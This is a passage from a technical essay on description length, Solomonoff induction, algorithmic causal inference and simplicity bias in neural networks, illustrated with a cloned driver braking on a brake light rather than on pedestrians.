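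Across all the configurations, the correlation between predicted and actual switch points was 0.976. The switch also moved in the expected directions. When color was a noisier cue, the networks gave it up for shape sooner. When shape was noisier, they left it for the watermark sooner. Larger watermark banks delayed the move to the watermark. (One figure caption in the paper has this last effect the wrong way round.)

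This is good evidence that the trade-off predicts what these networks do, but the description lengths come from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature in isolation, so they are not independent of the networks' behavior. The experiment therefore shows that learning speed on separate features, combined with how well each feature predicts, determines which feature a network uses when more than one is available. It doesn't show that the networks favor programs that are short by any other measure. The two experiments also test the ends of the window separately, so neither shows networks moving from the spurious model to the robust one and then to the Bayes-optimal one on a single dataset.

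Marty and colleagues list other limits. Their candidates use strictly separate features, whereas real tasks have many partly predictive features that interact. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a mixture of both features works best near the crossover. Because prequential coding needs many training runs, they tested only small images and a simple network with two hidden layers.

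### A similar formula for transformers

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar trade-off in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In one of their tasks, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network predicts the next ball. It can either memorize the contents of all D urns and infer which one the balls came from, or estimate the urn's proportions from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Memorizing fits the training sequences better but takes a longer description, especially when D is large.

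They write the log odds in favor of memorizing as

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the gap in loss and ΔK^β is a rescaled gap in description length. The main difference from the earlier formula is the exponent 1 − α, which makes evidence build up more slowly than the number of steps. This can move the crossover a long way. If evidence in the driving example grew with the square root of N, the switch at 2,475 frames would come at about 6 million instead.

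Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the lengths by running ordinary compression software on the code and data for each strategy, without using the network's learning curve. They then fitted α, β and γ to the network's predictions, and the resulting formula matched the transformers' outputs closely throughout training, with an average R² of 0.97 on a regression task. They caution that only two strategies matter in their tasks, and that they assume a simple link between compressed size and complexity for a transformer.

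In these experiments only the shorter strategy generalizes, so longer training can make the network worse on new urns. Widening the network's layers has a similar effect because it reduces the penalty on complexity. When D is so large that the two strategies give nearly the same predictions, the crossover may never happen, and the network then keeps the shorter strategy however long it trains. As in the exact tie, simplicity decides between the models, but here it favors the better one.

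### What Solomonoff's bound covers

The strongest general guarantee for a simplicity prior comes from Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory. His predictor M considers every program. It gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, drops those whose output contradicts the data so far, and predicts with the weighted mixture of the rest. Suppose the data come from a computable distribution μ. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* states the bound,

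Σ_t E_μ[(M(x_t | x_<t) − μ(x_t | x_<t))²] < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

The term in brackets is the difference between M's probability for the next symbol and the true one, given everything before it. E_μ is the average over sequences drawn from μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. The sum runs over all time but stays finite, so M's predictions must approach the true probabilities. For a sequence with no randomness, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* limits M to about 1.4 mistakes per bit of any program that generates the sequence. If a 240-bit program generates it, M makes at most about 333 mistakes in total.

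M mixes all programs, whereas MDL picks one, but the difference is usually small. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* shows that the shortest program typically dominates the mixture enough to be used alone for prediction.

The bound doesn't cover the cloned driver because it averages errors over histories drawn from μ. If μ is the process that produced the recordings, a history with a pedestrian ahead and the light off has probability zero, so M can be completely wrong after it without adding anything to the sum. If the light rule and the pedestrian rule were the only two candidates, with the lengths given earlier, M would give braking a probability of about 2^(−200) after such a history and still satisfy the bound.

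The bound still applies if μ itself includes a change, such as the driver's brake light breaking after 100,000 frames, because the whole sequence is still computable. M therefore eventually adapts. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives a version of the bound for this situation, in which the future error depends on how many bits it takes to describe μ given the data so far. But M adapts only because its data include what the driver really did after each wrong prediction. A policy that drives the car can't adapt this way because it observes only its own actions.

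Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a small example to show that even perfect prediction is not enough for acting well. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, which don't show where the prize was beforehand, correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability is 1/2.

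The error comes from treating the model's own choice as evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues correct it by treating the choice as an intervention, which requires knowing the causal order. The records don't show which answer is right, because they would look exactly the same if someone put the prize into whichever box was opened, and in that case the model's certainty would be justified. The problem disappears if the model can see where the prize is before it chooses, and rich enough observations often include this information.

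Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a more extreme result in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider a predictor like M that models an agent's actions and observations as one sequence. Each observation repeats the action before it, much as a brake light repeats the pedal. An adversary can choose the actions so that the predictor never reliably learns this rule. The guarantee fails because the actions don't come from any distribution in the predictor's hypothesis class.

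A standard correction that makes M's probabilities add up to 1 restores learning in worlds without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter also note that an agent choosing its own actions might never produce the bad sequences.

### Reversing the order of the two lengths

The light rule's 200-bit advantage depends on the language used to encode the rules. Another language could have a short built-in word for "pedestrian" but none for "brake light", so that the pedestrian rule takes 30 bits and the light rule takes 60. The invariance theorem allows this reversal because it only limits the difference in description length between languages to a constant, which can easily exceed 200 bits.

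The new code has a different effect in each of the three cases:

- In the exact tie, the odds are now 2^30 to 1, about a billion to one, for the pedestrian rule, and they stay there.
- When only the light rule errs, the pedestrian rule has the lower total from the first frame.
- When the light rule fits better, the pedestrian rule has the lower total for only about 146 frames. After that, the light rule's savings of 0.206 bits per frame outweigh its 30 extra bits.

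In Neth's example, the grue hypothesis is shorter on a specially built machine. Rathmanner and Hutter rule out such machines by requiring a "natural" one, whose interpreter is short on an agreed reference machine, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on one. A programmer can get a built-in word for "pedestrian" without such a contrived machine, by importing a vision library.

For a neural network, pretraining has much the same effect. A network that has already learned to recognize people needs fewer examples to learn "brake for a pedestrian", so the prequential length of that rule falls. Marty and colleagues suggest that one reason pretraining helps is that the network has already learned some of the structure the robust model needs. The full description length would also include the length of the pretrained network itself, as *In-context learning and Occam's razor* points out for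 learners in general. But both rules start from the same network, so its length cancels when they are compared.

Pretraining can also reduce a shortcut's description length. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) measured the description lengths of spurious and intended features in GPT-2, an early language model, by training small classifiers on its internal representations. In one sentiment task, the spurious feature had a length of 171 and the intended one 907. In another, the lengths were 897 and 159. Over ten tasks, the spurious feature was shorter in five and longer in five.

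The gap also affects how much fine-tuning data a model needs. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which the amount of data needed to make a model rely on the relevant feature depended on how easy that feature was to extract compared with the spurious one. The crossover formula predicts the same relationship.

More pretraining can reverse a model's preference between features that fit the training data equally well. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested versions of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on different amounts of text, on tasks that could be solved equally well with a linguistic feature or a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word. Even the versions with relatively little pretraining could represent both kinds of feature. But a preference for linguistic features began to appear only with more than a billion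 words of pretraining data, and it varied considerably between pairs of features. In one comparison, versions pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words made robust linguistic generalizations only when 1% of the fine-tuning examples distinguished between the two features.

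## Whether the causal model is the shortest one

Changing the description language can reverse which of two rules is shorter, so description length alone gives no general reason to expect the shorter rule to be causally correct. However, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) argue in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* that causes and mechanisms arise separately in nature, and that a description that keeps them separate is as short as any other, up to a constant. If they are right, a simplicity prior over models of the whole joint distribution tends to favor the causal model.

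### Mechanisms that share no information with their inputs

Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two devices. A source emits values of the cause X with probabilities P(X), and a machine turns each value into an effect Y with probabilities P(Y | X). If separate processes built the source and the machine, knowing how one works should not help describe the other.

Algorithmic mutual information measures that kind of help. For two objects s and t it is

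I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) − K(s, t),

where K(s, t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. This is the number of bits that a joint description saves. In *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, Janzing and Steudel (2009) give the example of two companies that sell T-shirts with the same elaborate pattern. One description of the pattern serves for both shirts, and nobody would believe that the designers came up with it independently.

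The postulate is that if X causes Y, then I(P(X) : P(Y | X)) = 0, up to a constant. The idea goes back to Lemeire and Dirkx, and Janzing and Schölkopf derive it from a broader principle that objects that share information must be causally linked. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) states it on the condition that P(X) and P(Y | X) are "independently chosen by nature".

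Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, illustrate the asymmetry with a solar cell. Moving the cell into the shade changes only P(sunlight), and fitting a more efficient cell changes only P(power | sunlight). It is hard to think of anything that changes P(power) without changing P(sunlight | power).

### Why the reverse description is no shorter

The inequality takes three steps, each up to a constant:

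1. P(X) and P(Y | X) determine the joint distribution P(X, Y), and the joint distribution determines both of them. So K(P(X, Y)) is the length of the shortest program for the pair.
2. By the postulate, describing the pair together saves nothing, so K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)).
3. P(Y) and P(X | Y) also determine the joint distribution, so their combined length is at least K(P(X, Y)).

Therefore, if X causes Y,

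K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

Janzing and Schölkopf also show that the right side is at most twice the left, and they explain the gap by counting. Suppose there are 1,024 possible sources and 1,024 possible machines. Naming one of each takes 10 + 10 = 20 bits. If each of the 1,048,576 pairings gives a different P(Y) and a different P(X | Y), then naming P(Y) takes 20 bits and naming P(X | Y) takes another 20.

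Their main example has a cause X that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and an effect Y = μ + λX + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the causal direction, P(X) takes almost no bits to describe, and P(Y | X) takes three numbers, μ, λ and σ. In the reverse direction, P(Y) is a curve with two humps, described by the same three numbers, and P(X | Y) is an S-shaped curve, described by two more, μ and λ/σ². At 10 bits per number, the causal description takes 30 bits and the reverse takes 50. The extra 20 bits repeat information that P(Y) already contains. If someone changed the S-curve without adjusting the humps to match, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves.

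Janzing and Steudel extend this to any smooth relationship of the form Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of X. Once P(X | Y) is known, a few extra numbers, such as the slope of f at one point, are enough to compute P(Y). Nearly all the bits used for P(Y) in the reverse description are therefore redundant, so the argument is strongest when P(Y) is complex.

The inequality allows ties. If the relationship is linear and everything is Gaussian, describing P(Y) takes two numbers whether or not P(X | Y) is known, so both directions are equally short. Ties also occur in stationary time series, where the same mechanism acts at every step. When that mechanism has a unique stationary distribution, the forward rule determines the backward rule. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that comparing lengths is not justified in this case, which is a problem for long recordings of steady driving.

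For small models, the causal direction also saves few bits. In the earlier rain and wipers example, the causal model uses the probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, while the reverse model uses 0.26, 9/13 and 1/37. The causal numbers look simpler, but the reverse description is longer by at most the bits needed to encode P(wipers on) = 0.26, about seven. A constant of a few hundred bits would be far larger than that difference.

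### From the postulate to a usable score

Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and a researcher has only samples, MDL methods choose a class of models and compute

L(X → Y) = L(M_X) + L(x | M_X) + L(M_Y|X) + L(y | x, M_Y|X).

Here x and y are the recorded values, M_X is a model of the cause, and M_Y|X is a model of the mechanism. The method computes the same total with X and Y swapped and picks the direction with the smaller total.

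Janzing and Schölkopf described a score of this kind in 2008 but doubted that it followed from their theory. One difficulty is that the shortest program for x, plus the shortest program for y given that program, has the same total length, up to a constant, when x and y are swapped. Any asymmetry between the two causal directions must therefore come from the models.

Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, prove that the data terms do no harm on average. They replace each L in the score with a Kolmogorov complexity and use the true distributions as the models. The expected total for X → Y is then

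K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + H(P(X, Y)),

up to a constant. The last term is the entropy of the joint distribution. It is the same in both directions, so it cancels, and what remains is the comparison in the postulate.

The proof covers distributions with finitely many values and rational probabilities. It does not show how close a practical code comes to Kolmogorov complexity. Marx and Vreeken also warn against codes that use the data to shorten the description of the model. In the wrong causal direction, samples of Y contain information about P(X | Y), so such a code can recover the wasted bits and remove the asymmetry.

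### Accuracy on real pairs

The standard test is the Tübingen collection, 108 real pairs of variables with a known causal direction, from fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. Most methods handle only the 99 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. Related pairs get less weight, and guessing scores 50%.

Budhathoki and Vreeken reported 67% on 95 pairs in 2017. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) introduced COMIC, which uses small neural networks as the mechanism models. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) introduced RDMDL, which estimates the description length of the cause more carefully.

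| Method | Accuracy in Tran and colleagues | Accuracy in Brogueira and Figueiredo |
|---|---|---|
| COMIC (2025) | 87% | 67% |
| RDMDL (2026) | – | 71.9% |
| SLOPE, an earlier MDL method | 72% | 73.3% |
| QCCD, an earlier MDL method based on quantiles | 77% | 69.6% |
| CAM, which compares the fit of additive models | 52% | 52.3% |

The two figures for COMIC, 67% and 87%, are hard to reconcile. Brogueira and Figueiredo did not run COMIC themselves, and they attribute the 67% to the COMIC paper, which gives 87%. They also discount COMIC's results because it trains on the benchmark. But Tran and colleagues describe fitting a new network to the measurements in each pair, with an objective that does not use the correct direction, so this training is much like fitting a regression.

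Most of these methods beat guessing, which is some evidence that causal directions tend to have shorter descriptions. It is weaker evidence for the postulate, because the older methods hardly measure the cause's distribution. Brogueira and Figueiredo tested how well the difference L(X) − L(Y) alone predicts the direction in four of the older methods, using AUROC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The difference alone scored between 49.0% and 55.6%, compared with 68.1% to 80.5% for the full methods, so nearly all their success came from how well one variable predicts the other.

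RDMDL does measure the cause, but its results are odd. Based on the published breakdown of its decisions, the cause term alone picks the right direction for 75.0% of the weighted pairs, the mechanism term alone for 64.2%, and the two together for 71.9%. The postulate suggests that when one term points the wrong way, the other should usually outweigh it, but Brogueira and Figueiredo found no such effect.

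Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, express the postulate as a prior instead of a code length. They use models flexible enough to fit the data equally well in either direction. Each model's prior treats the cause and the mechanism as independent. If one rewrites that prior in the other direction, the two parts are usually no longer independent, so the models spread their probability over different datasets. The chance of choosing the wrong direction is then

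½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions over datasets. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

On data simulated from the models themselves, the estimated chance of error was about zero. On the Tübingen pairs, the method's AUROC was 78.3%, slightly above the best baseline's 76.6%. The models are therefore easy to tell apart when their assumptions hold, and the errors on real pairs probably come mostly from violations of those assumptions.

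### Computable codes and tuned mechanisms

Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable code removes the guarantee, and the results can depend heavily on which code is used. Tran and colleagues tried several codes for the cause in COMIC and kept the mechanism networks the same. On one set of simulated pairs, accuracy was 59% with a uniform code based on the resolution of the data, 90% with a standard Gaussian code and 98% with a mixture of Gaussians.

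A code can also be wrong much more often than chance. In one simulated benchmark, the effect is a function of the cause multiplied by uniform noise. Brogueira and Figueiredo report accuracies of 6% for RDMDL and 7% for SLOPE on it, while two other MDL methods get every pair right. RDMDL and SLOPE both encode prediction errors as if they were Gaussian. Brogueira and Figueiredo leave finding conditions that guarantee RDMDL is correct to future work.

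The postulate can fail even with true Kolmogorov complexity. Budhathoki and Vreeken say it is justified for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what input we provide to it". But engineers often design mechanisms to suit the input they expect.

Suppose a camera adjusts contrast so that every brightness level in its output is equally common. Let X be the brightness of the scene and Y the brightness of the output. The adjustment curve must be the cumulative distribution of X, so it contains the same information as P(X). If that information takes 500 bits, describing P(X) and the curve separately takes 1,000. In the reverse direction, P(Y) is uniform and takes almost no bits, and the inverse curve takes 500. The description in the wrong direction is half as long, which is the largest gap the factor of two allows.

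Janzing and Schölkopf answer that shared information between a source and a machine shows that something links their designs, and here the link is the engineer who built the camera to respond to P(X). That explains the failure, but a learner that picks the direction with the shorter description still gets the causal direction wrong.

An expert driver may be a similar case. Drivers learn where pedestrians tend to appear and watch those places more closely, so their reactions contain information about the roads they learned on. How much this matters in practice is an open question, but imitation learning uses experts because they have adapted to their task.

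### Cancelling paths

The postulate can also fail when the question is which arrows exist. Take a car with cruise control, and let X be the slope of the road, Z the throttle and Y the speed relative to the set speed. In suitable units,

- Z = 2X + noise
- Y = 3Z − 6X + noise.

The controller opens the throttle by 2 for each unit of slope. Each unit of throttle adds 3 to the speed, and each unit of slope takes away 6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

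Y = 3(2X + noise in Z) − 6X + noise in Y = 3 × (noise in Z) + noise in Y.

The slope has dropped out, so X and Y are independent, as the designer of a cruise control would want. The true graph has three arrows, X → Z, X → Y and Z → Y. But the graph X → Z ← Y, with two arrows, also fits. If X and both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1, the model

- Y = noise with variance 10
- Z = 2X + 0.3Y + noise with variance 0.1

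gives exactly the same joint distribution.

The two models make different predictions about interventions. If someone sets the throttle by hand, the true model predicts that each extra unit raises the speed by 3. In the two-arrow model, the throttle is only an effect of slope and speed, so setting it leaves the speed unchanged.

The wrong model is also shorter. Apart from the means, which are zero, the true model has six parameters (three coefficients and three variances), and the wrong one has five. A common MDL code uses ½ log₂ N bits per parameter for N samples, so the wrong model is about 10 bits shorter at a million samples. More data cannot reverse this because both models fit equally well.

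Using Kolmogorov complexity also leads to the wrong graph. In the true model, the coefficient −6 is minus the product of the other two, 2 and 3, so a program can compute it from them. The mechanisms therefore share information, which violates the postulate. The five numbers in the wrong model have no such redundancy, so the wrong graph satisfies the postulate.

### How often faithfulness nearly fails

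The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if every independence in it follows from the graph's arrows. The cruise control example violates faithfulness because X and Y are independent even though an arrow joins them. De Haan and colleagues' result about recovering the expert's causal graph also depends on this assumption.

The usual defense is that exact violations have probability zero. With the coefficients 2 and 3 fixed, the third must be exactly −6, and a number drawn from a continuous range almost never equals a given value. Janzing and Schölkopf give the general version for variables with finitely many values. The unfaithful distributions form a set of measure zero, so they almost surely do not occur if each mechanism is drawn independently from a probability density.

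One objection is that a finite sample can't distinguish exact from near cancellation. Suppose the third coefficient is −5.9. The correlation between slope and speed is then about 0.03, and the two-arrow model loses only about 0.00072 bits per sample. If the true model's extra number takes 16 bits, the crossover formula puts the switch to the true model at about 22,000 samples. With fewer samples, the simplicity prior still favors the two-arrow model, which predicts that the throttle has no effect.

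Near misses are also much more common than exact ones. If the third coefficient is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, the chance that it lands within 0.1 of −6 is 1%. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1% chance of near cancellation, the chance of at least one would be 36%. These figures depend on the assumed range and sample size, but they show why a measure-zero argument is of little practical use when it rules out only exact cancellation.

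The other objection is that the cruise control's coefficients were not drawn at random. An engineer chose 2 because 6/3 = 2. Similarly, a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees cancels the effect of the weather on the room's temperature. Where controllers or skilled people keep something constant, we should expect cancellation, so the probability-zero argument does not apply.

### Joint codes and action-only codes

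Even where the postulate holds, it does not solve the problem for behavioral cloning. The inequality compares the lengths of complete descriptions of a joint distribution, including the distribution of the cause. In the two-hump example, the causal description takes 30 bits and the reverse description takes 50. The conditional parts alone take 30 bits for P(Y | X) and 20 for P(X | Y), so on that count the reverse description is shorter.

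When policies are compared in behavioral cloning, only the code length of the actions given the observations matters, because the bits needed to describe the observations are the same for every policy and cancel. Brogueira and Figueiredo make this point about regression in general. The code length of the inputs cancels when one compares regression models, but not when one compares causal directions, because each direction treats a different variable as the input. A cloned policy is a regression from observations to actions, so the postulate gives no reason to expect the shortest policy to be causal. This is an argument from the definitions, not an experimental result, but the brake light example gives a simple check.

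Suppose it takes 200 bits to describe what a pedestrian looks like, no bits to describe what the lamp looks like, and 40 bits to describe each link between two variables. The pedestrian rule then takes 240 bits and the light rule 40, as before. A joint code must also describe the camera images, including the pedestrians in them, and what makes the light come on.

| What the code describes | Pedestrian → brake → light | Pedestrian → light → brake |
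|---|---|---|
| Actions given observations | 200 + 40 = 240 bits | 40 bits |
| The whole joint distribution | 200 + 40 + 40 = 280 bits | 200 + 40 + 40 = 280 bits |

The joint code removes the light rule's 200-bit advantage, because both models' lengths now include the bits for the pedestrian. But the two models are then tied, since the light copies the pedal exactly and swapping the two variables changes neither the fit nor the length.

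The unreliable bulb from the earlier example breaks this tie. When braking occurs in 10% of frames, the bulb makes the light rule wrong in one frame in 1,000. With a joint code, the model in which the light causes the braking starts with no length advantage, so the first few failures count against it. With an action-only code, the light rule starts with a 200-bit advantage. The failures reduce that advantage by about 0.0114 bits per frame, so eliminating it takes about 17,500 frames.

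Under the joint code, the causal model is still only a few bits shorter than the fully reversed chain, light → brake → pedestrian, which fits equally well even with the faulty bulb. The reversed chain is longer because its probabilities are more awkward to write down. For the light and the brake, it uses 0.099 and 1/901, while the causal direction uses 0.1 and 0.99. A small change in the code could make the reversed chain shorter.

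## What trained neural networks treat as simple

The description lengths so far came from codes that a person chose. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. It uses no explicit code, but it can still favor one perfect fit over another, even in a model with only two weights.

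### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose a linear model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training data, y always equals x₁, and x₂ is always ten times x₁. Any weights with w₁ + 10w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The shortest fit to state is w = (1, 0), or "y = x₁".

With squared error, each training example pushes the weights along the direction (x₁, x₂), which here is always a multiple of (1, 10). If gradient descent starts from zero weights, it therefore stays on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 10). Only one perfect fit lies on that line:

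w = (1, 10)/101.

This is also the fit with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is about 0.1, compared with 1 for (1, 0). When x₁ = 1, x₁ contributes 1/101 to the prediction and x₂ contributes 100/101, or about 99%. If x₁ is the real cause of y and someone sets x₂ to zero, y is still 1 but the model predicts about 0.01.

Changing the units reverses the preference. If x₂ is measured in units a hundred times larger, then x₂ = 0.1x₁, the smallest-norm fit is (1, 0.1)/1.01, and 99% of the prediction comes from x₁. The smallest-norm fit therefore treats the variable with the larger scale as simpler, regardless of which rule is shorter to state.

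The norm can also serve as a description length. If the prior over weights is a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, writing the weights down to a fixed precision takes ‖w‖²/(2σ² ln 2) bits plus a constant. With σ = 1, the fit (1, 0) takes only 0.7 bits more than the smallest-norm fit, so a simplicity prior based on this code would barely distinguish them. Gradient descent from zero still reaches the smallest-norm fit every time. From any other starting point, it reaches the perfect fit closest to that point, so pretraining changes which fit it reaches.

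### One simple feature among many

Networks with hidden layers can show a stronger preference for simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece because one threshold separates the two classes. A "5-slab" feature needs four because the classes alternate across five regions.

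Shah and colleagues built a dataset with 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with random draws. Randomizing the linear feature lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while randomizing all the others made no difference. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet networks trained without the linear feature learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

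They repeated the test with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label 95% of the time and each 7-slab feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and got about 95% of test examples right. Their training accuracy was 98% to nearly 100%, apparently because they memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs. Shah and colleagues used one dataset size, so their networks might have switched to the better feature with more data, as the networks in Marty and colleagues' colored-digit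 test did.

Combining several independently trained networks did not help, since the combination still ignored every complex feature.

### Random weights as a prior

The researchers chose the number of linear pieces as a measure. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a prior in the network itself. They drew weights at random, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

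The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Seven binary inputs give 128 patterns, so there are 2^128 possible functions. In samples of up to 10 billion weight settings, the functions' frequencies followed a steep curve, on which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39).

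The common functions were also easy to compress. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string repeats earlier patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, as one would expect from a general bound for maps of this kind,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

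Let P(f) be the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. If the length of f is −log₂ P(f) bits, the most common function has a length of about 6.5 bits, and a function of average probability has a length of 128 bits. So an untrained network has a simplicity prior, in a code that depends on its architecture and how its weights are drawn.

This prior does not always favor one of the two braking rules. Suppose "pedestrian" and "brake light" are two of the seven inputs. The weights for every input come from the same distribution, so swapping the two inputs leaves the prior unchanged, and "brake for a pedestrian" and "brake when the light is on" are equally probable. The prior can favor one rule only if pedestrians and brake lights look different in the raw input, for instance because a pedestrian is a varying pattern over thousands of pixels.

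In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether the prior also affects trained networks. They used tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, because increasing the standard deviation of the initial weights in such networks weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained ten-layer networks to fit 64 of the 128 patterns perfectly and tested them on the other 64.

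About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training patterns equally well, so the choice among them depends only on the prior. A learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the test patterns. Networks with a standard deviation of 1 did well when the target function was simple, and networks with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

The second kind of network failed even though its prior still strongly favored simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit, so simple and complex functions have similar total probability. With a standard deviation of 8, it falls too slowly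 to offset the growing number of functions, so complex functions have most of the total probability.

Mingard and colleagues then multiplied the prior by the chance that functions of each complexity fit a random training set. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that networks learned in 1,000 training runs. Larger initial weights also increased test error on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, although the team couldn't calculate the full prediction for networks of that size.

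This is good evidence that trained networks behave as if they had a simplicity prior, because the researchers changed the prior while keeping the task the same. With a standard deviation of 1, however, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. So the bias toward simplicity that helps a network generalize can also lead it to a rule that is too simple.

### Predictive features and available features

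Two equally short rules can differ in how easily a network learns them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Each example was generated from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, whose signs both tended to match the label. Each number was multiplied by a scale factor, and the two were then embedded in a 100-dimensional input. Changing a scale factor changes a feature's availability but not how well it predicts the label. Each network's score, from −1 to 1, measured how much more it relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

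When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. They also relied more on a shortcut that was only 85% predictive than on the core feature if the shortcut was 64 times as large. Deeper networks were more biased.

The effect also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's color, even when the smaller shape's color predicted the label better. In a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, the background misled classifiers less when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed the background's color or removed patches of the background.

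Linear networks showed little bias in these experiments, whereas scale mattered in the example with x₂ = 10x₁. Hermann and colleagues' features are noisy, so they often predict different labels, and only one combination of them predicts best. If one feature becomes ten times larger, its best weight becomes ten times smaller and the predictions stay the same. In the earlier example, the features always agree, so many combinations fit the data equally well and the choice among them depends on scale.

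Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but this result depends on their measure, which tests whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function. In the linear case, the rescaling in their definition only multiplies the whole function by a constant, so the measure is always zero. The function still gives more weight to larger features. If two features are equally predictive and x₂ is ten times larger than x₁, the learned function is proportional to x₁ + 10x₂, as is the smallest-norm fit.

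One theory of ReLU networks predicts that a network will be more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ grows with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature would need to be only about 24% larger in scale to dominate. The theory uses several approximations, including a very wide network and little noise, so the exact threshold is unlikely to hold in practice.

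### Architecture and training procedure

Shah and colleagues describe the bias as a property of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The results from networks with random weights suggest that much of the bias is present before training starts. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the architecture, replacing the ReLU with a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with each version of the curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve validation accuracy.

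In one experiment, each training image joined a digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network whose activation function had been optimized for photographs relied more on the photograph after training on the same images.

This is evidence that the architecture affects the preference. But Teney and colleagues found that curve using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the choice between the two rules depended on data that distinguished them. The networks also never used the photographs as well as a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

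A weaker simplicity bias is sometimes better even when the data contain no shortcut. When Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify digits, the best activation functions were close to standard ones. When the networks had to predict the same digits as numbers, new activation functions gave higher accuracy, and the networks learned more complex functions. The best level of complexity also varied across 16 tabular datasets.

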